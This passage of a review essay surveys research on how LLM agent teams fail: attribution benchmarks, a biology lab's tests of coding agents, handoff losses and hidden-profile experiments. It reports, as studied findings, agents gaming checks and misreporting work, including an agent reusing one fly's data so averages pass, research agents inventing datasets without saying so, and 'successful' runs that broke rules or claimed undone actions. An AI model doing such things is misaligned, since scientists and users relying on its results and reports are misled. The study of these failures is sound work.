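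Some failures fit the categories poorly. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) includes three case studies of groups of agents that estimated probabilities. In one, the later agents in a sequence produced a confident estimate without checking whether the earlier ones had found real evidence, a clear failure of verification. In another, agents seeking consensus settled near the midpoint of their estimates. No single MAST mode describes this well, perhaps because it can happen without any agent doing anything obviously wrong.

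The failure categories also depend on how the systems studied distribute information. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), which concerns agents that keep their own private information, reports that Cemri and colleagues studied systems whose agents shared an orchestrator and a workspace. Three of the 14 modes (repeating steps, losing the conversation history and resetting the conversation) do not arise when each agent has its own context. Other failures arise only between agents with separate contexts, such as when one agent has a capability that the others never discover.

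### Finding the responsible agent and step

A developer can find where a particular run went wrong by reading its trace, but this takes time. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked whether a language model could do this instead, a task they named automated failure attribution. They built a benchmark, Who&When, from 184 failed runs by 127 multi-agent systems. A program had generated most of these systems, one for each question, and their runs lasted at most ten steps. The exception was Magentic-One, a hand-built system of five agents whose runs lasted up to 130 steps.

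Three experts marked the agent and the step responsible for each failure. This took 84 hours in total, or about 27 minutes per run, since they sometimes had to revisit websites to check whether an agent had missed something. They were unsure about 15 to 30 percent of their own labels, and discussed those until everyone agreed.

Zhang and colleagues then gave the traces to GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and had it look for the mistake in three ways. In the first, it read the entire trace at once. In the second, it read one step at a time and stopped at the first mistake it noticed. In the third, it decided which half of the trace contained the mistake, then repeated this on the chosen half until a single step remained. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over trials with and without the right answer to the original question in the prompt. The first two columns weight Magentic-One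 and the generated systems equally.

| Method | Right agent | Right step | Right step, Magentic-One only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 20.6 | 11.6 | 4.2 |
| Whole trace at once | 53.5 | 8.7 | 4.4 |
| One step at a time | 32.1 | 14.2 | 7.9 |
| Repeated halving | 40.5 | 13.6 | 6.9 |

The best method for finding the agent was right about half the time, but it did worse than guessing at finding the step. The best method for finding the step beat guessing by less than three percentage points. Naming the agent is easier because an agent usually acts several times, so a method can pick the wrong step and still name the right agent. On the longest traces, with 93 steps or more, all three methods almost never found the right step.

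These methods can still help someone who doesn't need the exact step. On the Magentic-One runs, reading the whole trace at once came within five steps of the experts' answer 43 percent of the time. All three methods correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the most frequent source of decisive errors, so they may be more useful for deciding which agent to improve than for explaining a single failure.

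Newer models do better, but are still wrong most of the time. *ReCast* (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3.5-27B on Who&When and a second benchmark, TraceElephant. When the models read one step at a time, they found the right step in 11 to 32 percent of runs, depending on the model and the data. None of the three is among the strongest models of 2026, so the figures may understate what prompting can achieve.

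Papers on purpose-built methods report further gains. *StepFinder* (2026) describes a small trained model that gives every step an anomaly score, and reports that it finds the right step significantly more often than methods that prompt a language model. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) presents EMFA, which follows how an error spreads through later steps, much as a distributed cognition analyst would, though without using the theory. The paper reports that EMFA had the best step accuracy of the methods compared, on both the generated systems and Magentic-One, but every method still found the right step much less often than the right agent.

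One possible reason is that most methods work from the trace without a map of who can communicate with whom, as *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026) points out. In the crash brief, the reviewer correctly says that the draft and notes agree. The message looks like a mistake only to someone who knows that the reviewer could have had the report and didn't.

### When a failure has more than one cause

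Low scores may also reflect a problem with the question, because a failure doesn't always have one responsible step. Zhang and colleagues call a mistake in a failed run a *decisive error* if replacing it with a correct action would make the run succeed. In this hypothetical run, the earlier steps stay the same and the later steps change as needed "to ensure correctness". When a run has several decisive errors, the earliest one counts as the answer.

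In the crash brief, the searcher dropped the column heading, the writer applied the figure to whole towns, and the reviewer passed the draft. The failure would have been prevented if the searcher's note had included the heading, the writer's paragraph had been more cautious, or the reviewer had asked which streets the figure covered. If all three actions count as mistakes, all three are decisive, and the searcher gets the blame only because it acted first. This rule doesn't identify which mistake is the most important or the easiest to fix.

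Another difficulty is that when a run contains two independent mistakes, neither may count as decisive. Suppose the searcher drops the heading and the writer separately misstates the year of the study, and either mistake alone would make the brief unacceptable. If an analyst corrects only one of them, the run still fails. Zhang and colleagues avoid this result by letting the later steps change too, which would also correct the year. The searcher's mistake then becomes decisive, but only because the imagined run includes a second repair that the analyst did not set out to test.

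The reviewer also may not have made a mistake, since it followed its instructions. The fault may lie in those instructions or in the reviewer's lack of access to the report. Neither is an action by an agent during the run, so neither fits this definition, even though changing either might prevent many similar failures.

Researchers have not settled on one definition of which step to blame for a failure. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) uses the earliest incorrect action that contributed to the failure, and does not require that correcting it would have saved the run. *DeFA* (2026) notes that some runs in Who&When Pro, a newer benchmark, have several acceptable answers. For one system in that benchmark, in which agents debate in rounds, the labels give only an agent and a round, so *BLADE* (2026) counts any turn by the right agent in the right round as correct.

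These choices affect the scores. StepFinder, for example, is designed to pay more attention to important early steps, which may help partly because the labels favour the earliest decisive error. Someone repairing a system would often benefit more from knowing all the decisive errors and any missing information that made them possible, since giving the reviewer access to the report might be easier than preventing the earliest error.

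### A model's written reasoning as evidence

Many models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and a trace may include it. An ethnographer might welcome this reasoning as a participant's running commentary. Its value depends on whether the analyst treats it as part of the work or as an explanation of it.

Written reasoning functions in the work like any other medium, since it enters the context window and becomes input to the model's later text. If the searcher had written "this covers only the treated streets" before leaving the heading out of its note, the analyst would know that the qualification was lost when the searcher wrote the note, not when it read the table. That would help settle the question that the rest of the trace leaves open.

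A model's stated reasoning is limited evidence of why it produced an answer. The model generates a stated reason in the same way as the rest of its text, and the trace doesn't guarantee that this reason matches the computation behind the answer. An analyst can test a passage of reasoning by removing or altering it and running the next step many times. If the results don't change, the passage probably had little influence. Something the reasoning never mentions may also have affected the output.

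The attribution experiments show that a model's reasoned answer can be very unreliable, although they tested models explaining failures in work that was not their own. GPT-4o was asked for its reasoning when it read whole Magentic-One traces, yet more than 95 percent of its answers named a different step from the experts'. Zhang and colleagues report that asking for reasoning did improve accuracy. Models trained to reason at length gave mixed results. When reading one step at a time, OpenAI's o1 found the right step 13.8 percent of the time, compared with 7.9 percent for GPT-4o and 6.9 percent for DeepSeek R1.

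People who use agents often rely on the model's own reports of its work. The developers in Tang and colleagues' data asked questions such as "is your task finished?" and told the assistant to list its changes in a file, apparently because the full history had become too long to read. The model's answer is new text and may not match the log. On the platforms that Chen and colleagues observed, a widely discussed post made the similar point that an agent with memory files remembers only what it chose to write down about an event.

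Qiao and colleagues found a more limited use for written reasons. The three models that sorted developers' prompts had to give a reason before choosing each label. Where the models disagreed, the researchers read the reasons to find which definitions were unclear, rewrote those definitions, and had new sessions of the models label every prompt again. The researchers could use the reasons this way without assuming that any of them described how a model had reached its choice.

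## Errors that arise when information changes form

In the crash brief, the searcher's note kept the 19 percent figure but dropped the limit on what it covered. Errors like this enter during propagation and are easy to miss because the number is still right. Some of the most detailed examples from agents' work come from a biology laboratory whose researchers examine both an agent's answer and how the agent reached it.

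### A laboratory that tests agents

*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), published by the research institute Data & Society in July 2026, describes fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory. Biologists and computer scientists there test AI agents on ordinary laboratory tasks, such as computing a summary statistic or drawing a plot. The agents include Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, both built for programming. The team writes the tasks and runs them repeatedly with different agents, versions and prompts to learn whether an agent can complete a well-defined task in a way that scientists would accept as sound method.

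The team sets the conditions, lets the agents finish a run, and then reads the outputs, traces and logs. Passi and Singh observed the team, and their cases draw on notes from meetings between October and December 2025, mostly with the lead researcher, whom they call Ryo. Their readers therefore learn about a run through a trace, Ryo's account of it, and the fieldnotes, and information could be lost at each stage.

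The fieldwork is part of a wider ethnographic project. At Data & Society's public discussion *The Craft of Science with AI* in March 2026, Singh said he tries to stay close to the places where scientists make judgements, such as lab meetings and troubleshooting sessions. This approach has much in common with cognitive ethnography, but Passi and Singh do not use distributed cognition. They use the cases to argue for a framework for human oversight.

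The team does not report how many runs it examined or how often each problem occurred. Most of the runs involve one agent with tools, and the agents date from 2025. The cases are good evidence of how certain errors can happen, but not of how common those errors are.

### One fly for the whole group

One task used video of fruit flies walking while an LED turned on and off. Tracking software had estimated each fly's forward speed in every frame, and the agent had to compare speeds with the LED on and off. The laboratory usually averages each fly's speed first and then averages across the flies. The agent produced a tidy file with values inside the benchmark's tolerance, so the team initially believed it had succeeded.

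When the team reviewed the agent's steps, it found that the agent had never calculated an average for each fly. The agent had, in effect, copied the data from one fly with a heavily labelled track and used it for all the others. By chance, this fly's speeds were close to the group's averages. Passi and Singh quote a description of the result from their fieldnotes: "numerically right but methodologically wrong".

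The shortcut can keep the mean correct while hiding the variation between flies. Suppose four flies walk at 4, 9, 10 and 17 millimetres per second, so their mean speed is 10. If an agent copies the data from the fly at 10 for the other three, the mean is still correct, but the standard deviation, a measure of how much the flies differ, falls from about 5.4 to zero. A biologist using this data would think that every fly walked at the same speed, and would trust the mean much more than the original speeds justify.

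The success also depends on which fly the agent uses. If the benchmark accepts any answer within 1 of the true mean, an answer based on the fly at 9 would also pass, but one based on the fly at 4 or 17 would fail. An agent that picked a fly at random would pass half the time.

In distributed cognition terms, the content moved from a table of individual flies to a file of summary values. The values stayed close to correct, but a number that should have described the group described one fly, and nobody could discover this from the file alone. *BixBench3*, a computational biology benchmark published in August 2026, has a similar failure category called "incomplete data", which covers cases where an agent analyses fewer samples than the prompt specified, even if the smaller analysis runs successfully.

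### From a fly's leg to a label

Another task asked the agent to classify the movement of a fly's leg. The leg is in *stance* when it is planted on the ground and in *swing* when it moves through the air. Getting from the video to these labels takes several changes of form, and an error could enter at any of them:

| Form | How the analysis produces it | An error that could enter |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Tracking software records where each leg tip is in every frame | The software follows the wrong point on the body |
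| Velocity | The agent calculates how fast the position changes | A wrong frame rate makes every speed too high or too low |
| Smoothed velocity | The agent evens out short spikes | Too little smoothing leaves noise that looks like movement |
| Swing or stance | The agent labels speeds above a threshold, 20 in Ryo's example, as swing and those below it as stance | The agent applies the threshold to the unsmoothed speeds |
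| Labels for walking periods | A second file shows when the fly is walking, and the agent keeps only the labels from those periods | The two files do not line up |

The last step matters because a fly also moves its legs when grooming, and "swing" and "stance" would be misleading labels for those movements.

Ryo's first check was to plot the positions of the left and right front legs on the same graph. A walking fly's legs alternate, so if one line doesn't rise as the other falls, something has already gone wrong. Like the navigators' use of a third bearing, this check relies on a known fact about the world to make an error visible once someone has drawn the data. Ryo accepted that a trained classifier could also be valid, but the advantage of a threshold was that he could see it as a line across the graph and check the labels against it.

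One error that Ryo described can still go unnoticed in the plots. The programming language Python counts items in a list from 0, while MATLAB, also common in laboratories, counts from 1. If an agent moves frame numbers from one to the other without correcting for this, every label can land on the frame next to the right one, and the code runs without an error message. Passi and Singh report this as a hazard but do not describe a run in which it happened.

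In another invented example, a recording has 400 frames, and the leg switches between swing and stance 40 times. One switch comes at frame 11, where the leg leaves the ground after ten frames of stance. If every label moves one frame later, frame 11 is wrongly labeled stance, the label from frame 10, but frame 12 is still correctly labeled swing, the label from frame 11. Each switch therefore produces one wrong label, so the shift mislabels 40 frames, or 10 percent of the recording.

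On a graph 20 centimetres wide, each frame takes up half a millimetre, so the shifted plot looks the same as the correct one. The legs still alternate, and the total time in swing changes by at most one frame, so a benchmark that checked only this total would pass the analysis. But every step would appear one frame late, a serious problem for a biologist who wanted to match each step to a recording of nerve activity.

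Collecting more data would not remove the delay, because the shift always goes in the same direction. Kristin Branson, who builds machine learning tools for biologists, said at the Data & Society discussion that biased mistakes are worse than purely random ones for some statistical analyses.

A change of medium can also expose an error, as the chart did for the navigators. At the same event, Nicole Nelson, who studies scientific methods at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, compared a scientist pipetting by hand with a robot pipetting. The scientist can hear when the pipette draws in a bubble. Nobody hears the robot's bubbles, but the robot graphs the pressure in the line. Because air compresses and liquid does not, a bubble gives the graph an odd shape, which even someone who has never used a pipette can learn to recognise. The frame shift leaves no such sign on Ryo's plots, so somebody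 would have to create one, for example by running the analysis on a short test recording in which the leg is known to lift at frame 11.

*EpiBench* (2026) tests agents on data about how cells regulate their genes. Its manual review of 25 evaluations found recurring failures, including using the wrong unit, statistic or layer of data, and misapplying a threshold. These mistakes were often minor in the code, but they determined whether the final answer matched the data.

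### When a pass changes its meaning

Benchmark scoring also changes the form of information by reducing a whole run to a pass or a fail. The meaning of a pass depends partly on the reference answer and the prompt.

Passi and Singh list a flawed reference among the problems the laboratory met, but give no example. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) found flawed references in τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents handle a simulated customer's requests about flights or shop orders. Some task definitions left out legitimate ways to solve the problem, so one part of the scoring could accept an alternative solution while another penalised the agent for changing the database. In other cases, the simulated customer confirmed an action and ended the conversation in the same message, so the agent never carried out the action and the run passed by accident. The study found only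 a few such cases.

The laboratory's main disagreement about prompts was over how much of the method to give the agent. A "minimal" prompt contained little beyond the goal, the data and the desired output. A "maximal" prompt added intermediate steps, file conventions and ready-made functions for reading the data. Rachel, who supervised the project, worried that a maximal prompt could "smuggle a solution" into the test.

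Suppose the maximal prompt for the leg task included a function that lined up the two files. The agent would be much less likely to make the one-frame error. Both prompts could make useful tests, but only a pass with the minimal prompt would be evidence that the agent could line up the files by itself. The team also pointed out that other scientists would write their prompts differently, so a test built around one expert's detailed prompt might not predict how well the agent works for anyone else.

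In a small experiment, the agent did slightly worse with the minimal prompt than with the maximal one, but the maximal prompt used more tokens, which determine the cost of a run. Ryo had expected the minimal prompt to produce more output because the agent would have to explore more. Passi and Singh don't report scores or the number of runs, so this is weak evidence about which prompt is better, but it suggests that supplying more of the method won't necessarily make a run cheaper.

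### Three properties that can come apart

The laboratory's cases involve three separate properties. An output is correct if it matches the right answer. A procedure is correct if it is an acceptable method for the task. A value is still linked to what was measured if it describes the flies, frames or streets it is supposed to.

| Case | Output | Procedure | Link to the thing measured |
|---|---|---|---|
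| One fly for the whole group | Within tolerance | Wrong | Broken, because the value describes one fly |
| One-frame shift | Time in swing is right, but 10 percent of the labels are wrong | The steps are right and in the right order | Broken, because the labels describe neighbouring frames |
| Good analysis with a flawed reference | Correct, but the benchmark marks it wrong | Correct | Intact |

It is useful to distinguish the frame shift from mistakes in procedure, even though it is arguably one too. A reviewer could read that the agent smoothed the speeds, applied the threshold and kept only the walking periods, and find nothing wrong with the method. To catch the shift, the reviewer would have to compare a label with its video frame.

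Agents can follow correct procedures and still reach different conclusions. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) reports 160 analyses of four research questions by AI agents with opposing personas. An AI review found no major methodological errors in 137 of them, yet those 137 reached opposing conclusions. Human experts also judged analyses from both sides to be sound. When several methods are acceptable, a scientist therefore needs to know which one the agent used, and ideally whether the other methods lead to the same conclusion.

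An agent can also compute the correct result and then fail to submit it, as GPT-5.5 did in seven of the evaluations that the *EpiBench* reviewers examined. In four of these, the correct answer appeared in the agent's output before the agent replaced it with a more familiar default or with what biologists would normally expect.

### What an output check can test

An output check compares the result with a reference, so it can directly test only whether the output is correct, and only for the features it compares. *BIABench* (2026), a benchmark for analysing microscope images, describes a run by GPT-5.6 Sol in which the agent had to count small bright spots in cell nuclei under different conditions. The agent put the conditions in the right order, but for normal cells it found an average of 1.2 spots per nucleus, while the reference had 36. A check that compared only the order would therefore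 miss the error in the counts.

Testers can also learn something about the procedure from outputs by changing the data and running the agent again. In the invented example, they could double the speed of every fly except the one at 10. The speeds would then be 8, 18, 10 and 34, with a correct mean of 17.5. An agent that relied on the fly at 10 would give the same answer as before. This test works only if the testers think of a change that affects the shortcut and the proper method differently.

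Luo and Peng (2026), in *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory*, use a related method to test whether agents succeed by coming across the answer in their sources. They compare agents' scores when the sources contain the correct answer with their scores when a wrong value appears in the same place. In one set of tests, scores were 19.1 to 25.9 percentage points higher with the correct answer. The agents' success therefore depended partly on the value they found, which their correct answers alone would not show.

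*The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025) studied two systems that run experiments and write research papers without human help. Both sometimes invented datasets, or used only part of the data they were given, without mentioning this in the paper. The researchers then had a language model look for methodological flaws. Its judgements were 51 percent accurate, about chance, when it had only the finished paper, and 74 percent accurate when it also had the logs and code. Much of the evidence of the flaws was lost when the systems wrote the papers, so a reviewer has to examine the work itself.

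Some of the benchmark studies in this section measure how often agents reach a correct outcome through a bad procedure, though none of the studies uses distributed cognition. Cao and colleagues rechecked the τ-bench runs that had counted as successes to see whether the agent had followed the rules, reported data accurately, done what it claimed to have done, and respected the customer's wishes and questions. Between 27 and 78 percent of the successes had at least one violation, depending on the model and the type of task. On the shop tasks, Mistral-Large-3 originally scored 68 percent and Kimi-K2-Thinking 61 percent. When only runs without violations counted, Kimi scored 27 percent and Mistral 16 percent.

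GPT-5 judged the violations, including those in its own runs. The researchers manually reviewed all 131 cases it had flagged among the successful airline runs and confirmed about 94 to 95 percent of them. This review does not measure how many violations GPT-5 missed. Their method also treats every violation as equally serious.

*Willful Disobedience* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke at least one rule in 48 of 58 runs that had perfect scores on a successor to τ-bench. One common violation was writing to the user and calling a tool in the same message, which often makes no difference to the outcome. A high violation rate may therefore include many violations that a customer would never notice.

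### Is a right result enough?

The proxy fly arguably did no harm. Someone who wanted only the average speed got it, within the accepted tolerance. Requiring the laboratory's usual method could also rule out better ones. At the Data & Society discussion, Nelson gave the example of aeroplanes, which don't flap their wings like birds. This is fine for travel but not for understanding how birds fly.

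Some results also don't need a record of how they were produced, because anyone can check them directly. For example, if an agent finds two factors of a large number, a user can multiply them to check the result.

The fly speeds are different, because the laboratory could tell that the average was right only by comparing it with a reference it already had. A scientist who uses an agent on new data usually has no such reference, since the answer is what they want to find out. Their reasons for believing the result must come mainly from the procedure and the link between the values and the animals. A pass on a benchmark is useful mostly as evidence of how the agent will perform on new data, and the proxy fly provides almost no such evidence, because the next fly might be the one at 4 or 17.

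People also use more of an agent's work than the benchmark checks. A biologist may need the variation between flies to judge whether the light had a real effect. In customer service, an agent can leave the database correct but tell the customer about a refund rule that doesn't exist, and the customer may act on it.

A correct result is enough when someone can verify it independently and nobody will rely on anything else the agent produced. Otherwise, a person or program has to check more, but not necessarily the whole trace. For example, the laboratory could have asked for each fly's average speed as well as the group's. The proxy-fly agent would then have had to calculate the averages properly, invent them, or deliver a table in which every fly walked at exactly the same speed.

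## Errors that arise when one agent hands work to another

In the biology laboratory, a single agent usually carried out a whole analysis. When several agents share a task, information also has to pass from one context window to another. The message in a handoff includes everything the scaffold places in the receiver's context window or lets the receiver fetch, such as a notes file. A handoff succeeds if it gives the receiver the information it needs for its part of the task.

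An agent that drops a detail while rewriting a table still has the table in its context window and can check it again. After a handoff, the receiving agent often has only the message, so it can't recover a detail the sender left out and may not know that anything is missing.

### Four ways a handoff fails

A sender may leave out a fact that the receiver needs. In the crash brief, the officer asked about towns that lower their speed limit, but the planner asked the searcher only how much crashes fell. The searcher never saw the officer's request, so it had little reason to think it mattered whether a lower limit applied to certain streets or a whole town.

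A sender may also pass a fact on but compress it too far, as the searcher did when it dropped the column heading. Compression can mislead even when everything left in the message is true. *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong* (Imel, Charradi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a hospital choosing a scanner supplier. One supplier passed every electrical safety inspection but took nine days to answer urgent repair calls. A summary that mentions only the inspections is accurate but could lead the hospital to choose the wrong supplier.

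Sometimes the agent receiving the work treats a guess as an established fact. The searcher didn't note where the number of crashes had fallen. The writer assumed it had fallen across whole towns, and the officer read this assumption as a finding because the writer hadn't separated it from the report's figure.

Errors also arise when no agent asks for missing information. The writer could have asked which streets the 19 percent covered, but the scaffold had already discarded the searcher's context window, so a new agent would have had to find and read the report again. The reviewer had no instructions to ask. The failure taxonomy by Cemri and colleagues includes failing to ask for clarification as a failure mode.

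Each failure has a different possible fix. The planner could include the officer's original request in every handoff. The notes file could require a field for what each figure covers, and the writer could mark its assumptions. The scaffold could keep the searcher available for questions until the officer approves the page.

Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, tested such failures separately, using tasks for which they knew exactly what each message had to contain. In their simplest example, one agent knows which of two connectors a customer ordered, and another knows which one the shop delivered. If each agent sends only its estimate of the probability that the two match, both send 50 percent whatever they have seen. Both estimates are correct, but nobody can work out from them whether the connectors match. In a longer version that also involved capacities and temperatures,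 combining such estimates gave the right answer in 44 of 60 cases, while sending the specifications themselves gave it in all 60.

Another experiment tested the value of having the receiving agent ask for what it needs. One agent held a manual of yes-or-no decisions, and the other knew which entry it needed. If the manual has 64 entries, an agent that doesn't know the question has to send all 64 answers, or 64 bits. If the other agent asks first, the question takes 6 bits and the reply takes 1. With messages limited to 64 tokens, two Qwen3.5 models answered all 100 cases correctly when the question came first, and 74 when it didn't. The advantage disappeared when a program packed the manual into a compact code, because it all then fitted into one message. A smaller model, Gemma-4-E4B, gained nothing from asking first, since it left the question out of 32 of its 50 exchanges.

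### How losses accumulate

Suppose a finding passes through five handoffs, and each handoff keeps a needed qualification with probability 0.9. The qualification survives all five with probability 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. About four in ten qualifications are lost, even though each handoff looks fairly reliable alone. To keep 95 percent of them, each handoff would have to keep about 99 percent.

The 0.9 is an invented figure, and the multiplication assumes that every kind of qualification is equally likely to survive a handoff. In practice, some are probably much easier to lose than others. Suppose half of them always survive and the other half survive each handoff with probability 0.8. The average at the first handoff is still 0.9, but the share that survives all five rises from 0.59 to 0.66. For the vulnerable half, that share is only 0.33. If column headings belong to the vulnerable half, the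 system will keep losing the same kind of fact across runs.

Dependence can also make the result worse. For example, a scaffold that summarises more aggressively as a run gets longer makes later handoffs riskier than earlier ones. But the calculation assumes that nobody restores a qualification once it is lost. A reviewer who opened the original sources and restored half of the lost qualifications would raise the 0.59 to about 0.80.

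### When each agent holds part of the answer

In a chain of handoffs, one agent starts with a fact and later agents may lose it. A group can also fail when its members can talk freely and together have all the facts they need. In 1985, the psychologists Stasser and Titus introduced the *hidden profile*, a way to study this failure in human groups. The facts that every member knows together favour a wrong option. Each member also knows something the others don't, and combining these private facts reveals the right option. Groups tend to discuss what everyone already knows, and often choose wrongly.

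*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2026) adapts this design for language models. In one task, four agents act as village leaders choosing where to evacuate. They all know that West City has well-stocked hotels, that East Town offers shelter and volunteers, and that a mudslide blocks the walking trails to North Hill. Each agent also knows one fact that the others don't, but nobody tells the agents that their information differs. The four facts are that the river is just below the bridge to West City, that a dam upstream is about to release water, that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel to East Town, and that a massive fire has blocked the truck. Together, these facts rule out the bridge and the tunnel, which leaves the driveway to North Hill.

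Li and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and Meta on 65 decision tasks. An agent with all the facts chose correctly 80.7 percent of the time, but agents that each had only part of the information chose correctly 30.1 percent of the time after discussing it. Gemini-2.5-Pro did best in discussion, at 67.1 percent, but it scored 98.1 percent with all the facts. People also did worse in discussion. On three of the tasks, members of 24 human groups chose correctly 38.5 percent of the time after a discussion, compared with 60.4 percent for people who had all the facts. On the same tasks, GPT-4.1 scored 23.3 percent after discussion and 73.3 percent with all the facts.

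Li and colleagues changed how the discussion worked on 18 tasks to find out whether the agents failed to share their facts or failed to use them. The table shows the percentage of correct choices.

| How the agents communicated | GPT-4.1 | Gemini-2.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 3.7 | 17.3 |
| An extra agent summarised each round | 24.1 | 71.3 |
| Each agent shared one or two facts per round and gave a reason to doubt the leading option | 80.0 | 72.7 |
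| Each agent's first message contained everything it knew | 92.6 | 98.2 |

Both models could usually find the answer once the facts were in the conversation. Li and colleagues conclude that the agents agree too early because they fail to consider what others might know but haven't said. Telling the GPT-4.1 agents that their information differed raised their score on three tasks to only 36.7 percent, and telling them to share everything raised it to 46.7 percent.

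The prompt may have contributed to agents not sharing what they knew, because it limited each message to one or two sentences. That would discourage an agent from listing every fact it had, though each agent typically had only one private fact, which would fit within the limit. The tasks were also designed to be unusually hard for groups. GPT-4.1 generated 200 candidate tasks, and the researchers kept the 57 that it usually solved with all the facts and rarely solved with only some. In these tasks, the facts that every agent knew pointed to the wrong answer. That isn't always true in ordinary work, so the 30.1 percent success rate is not an estimate of how often agent teams succeed there.

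Newer models show the same gap. Imel and colleagues repeated the 65 tasks with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Its groups voted correctly 24.6 percent of the time, compared with 89.7 percent when the model had every fact. A text-matching program found that the agents stated their private facts in full in only 1.7 percent of cases, although it would have missed paraphrases. A separate decision-maker did worse after reading the full discussion (25.6 percent) than with no notes (35.9 percent).

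Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Consilience*, report a similar result for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which scored 43.1 percent after ordinary discussion and 95.4 percent when given all the facts. They then added a controller that decides at each turn which agent should speak and what to ask it for. With a simple rule-based controller, the same model solved every task. Across models, accuracy fell most when the controller could no longer ask a quiet agent for its facts.

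However, agents can exchange enough information and still fail to combine it. *PerspectiveGap* (2026), a benchmark for the prompts that brief each agent, cites this result from an earlier test, Silo-Bench. Imel and colleagues found one way this can happen. They gave a decision-maker notes containing every fact, each labelled with the agents who had stated it. In the hidden-profile arrangement, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash chose correctly 72.8 percent of the time with the labels and 97.2 percent without them. The model gave extra weight to facts labelled with many names, even though those facts had more names only because the researchers had assigned them to every agent.

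Although none of these experiments uses distributed cognition, they are relevant to its idea of a horizon of observation. The agents could all read the whole conversation, but this didn't help them with facts that nobody had mentioned.

### The cost of adding an agent

Each new agent can bring facts and skills, but it also adds handoffs. In *The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI*, Canhui Liu (2026) proposes a way to compare the benefits with the drawbacks. The argument comes from organisation theory, where researchers have long studied when a firm should do work itself and when it should buy it from others.

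Liu calls a group of agents a *partial organisational analogue*. Like a firm or department, it divides work into roles, coordinates parts that depend on each other, follows routines, passes work across boundaries and produces results as a group. But agents have no careers, shared loyalties or moral responsibility to hold these arrangements together, so prompts, memory, tools and permissions have to do it. A committee of people can also combine different experience and make a decision more legitimate, whereas several copies of one model may produce what reads like a debate without any independent evidence behind it.

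*Contextual transaction cost* is Liu's term for what it costs to make information about a task usable when it crosses a boundary, for example from one agent to another. For each event in a run, such as a handoff or a check, Liu adds up six quantities:

cost of an event = w₁τ + w₂H + w₃C + w₄D + w₅V + w₆G

The weights, w₁ to w₆, set how much each quantity counts. The cost of a run is the sum over all its events.

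| Term | What it measures | Example from the crash brief |
|---|---|---|
| τ | Tokens used and time spent | The text the reviewer has to read |
| H | A handoff between agents | The searcher's notes going to the writer |
| C | Information lost in compression | The missing column heading |
| D | Change of meaning, or semantic drift | "Certain streets" becoming "towns" |
| V | Effort spent on checking | The reviewer's comparison of draft and notes |
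| G | The cost of permissions and controls | The officer's approval step |

Adding agents pays, according to Liu, when

extra gains from specialisation + parallel work + diversity + verification > extra contextual transaction cost + computing cost + governance risk

Governance risk is the danger that the agents' work lacks adequate oversight or that nobody can be held accountable for it. For the crash brief, a second searcher could add parallel work and diversity if it read other reports, but one that used the same model to read the same report would mostly use more resources. Giving the reviewer the full report would improve verification, but checking would take more effort.

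The inequality is hard to dispute because it amounts to little more than adding agents when the benefits exceed the costs. It is useful because it lists costs that a developer might overlook, though they are harder to measure than to list. Tokens and changes of meaning have no common unit, so the total depends on the weights. The inequality may also count some costs twice, since tokens affect both τ and the computing cost.

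The gains are also uncertain. Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* that interacting agents can develop abilities that none of them has alone. If so, adding up each agent's separate contribution could underestimate the benefit of a team.

### The simulation and the real runs

To test these ideas, Canhui Liu simulated 8,000 office-type tasks. Each task was a set of seven numbers describing features such as its complexity, how easily it could be split up and how easily the result could be checked. No language model carried out the tasks. Rules in the simulation converted the numbers into gains and costs for seven ways of organising agents. Liu calculated efficiency as quality multiplied by the probability of success, divided by one plus a weighted total cost.

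| Form | How it works | Success rate | Contextual share of total cost | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | An orchestrator picks an arrangement to suit the task | 63.9% | 19.1% | 24.23 |
| Blackboard | Agents use one shared record of the task and evidence | 59.4% | 33.7% | 20.41 |
| Market | Agents take on parts of the work through structured contracts | 45.8% | 61.0% | 12.83 |
| Single agent | One agent does everything | 39.4% | 0% | 12.80 |
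| Pipeline | Each agent does one step and passes on the result | 33.8% | 64.3% | 8.52 |
| Hierarchy | A manager divides the work and combines the results | 28.3% | 78.8% | 4.89 |
| Committee | Agents debate in ordinary text | 15.2% | 92.9% | 0.11 |

Liu concludes that arrangements copied from human organisations often do badly when they add handoffs without preserving evidence. Efficiency was 91 percent lower in the quarter of cases with the highest contextual transaction cost than in the quarter with the lowest.

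Much of this follows from the simulation's own assumptions. The efficiency formula includes contextual transaction cost in the total cost, so a higher transaction cost necessarily lowers efficiency. The adaptive form can take these costs into account when it picks an arrangement, so its good performance is unsurprising. The committee's average quality was 1.74, compared with 43.84 for a single agent, but this gap reflects how severely the rules penalise free-text debate more than how real agents behave. The large number of tasks makes the averages precise but doesn't make the rules more realistic. The simulation does show that Liu's assumptions are enough to produce this ranking.

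Another simulated experiment varied how often the agents made the same errors and how they communicated. For debate in ordinary text, the most efficient number of agents was one, however much their errors overlapped. A shared record could support more agents when their errors overlapped little. A hybrid that included structured contracts supported five to ten, depending on the overlap. Agents that repeat each other's mistakes understandably add little. The result for text debate, however, mainly reflects the large overhead the simulation assigns to that kind of communication, because even fairly independent agents weren't worth adding.

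Liu also ran real models on small tasks in software repair, legal review, answering questions about long documents and combining research literature. The commercial models, GPT-4.1-mini, Gemini-2.5-Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, had 12 runs for each form of organisation, and the open models, Qwen2-7B and Mistral, had eight.

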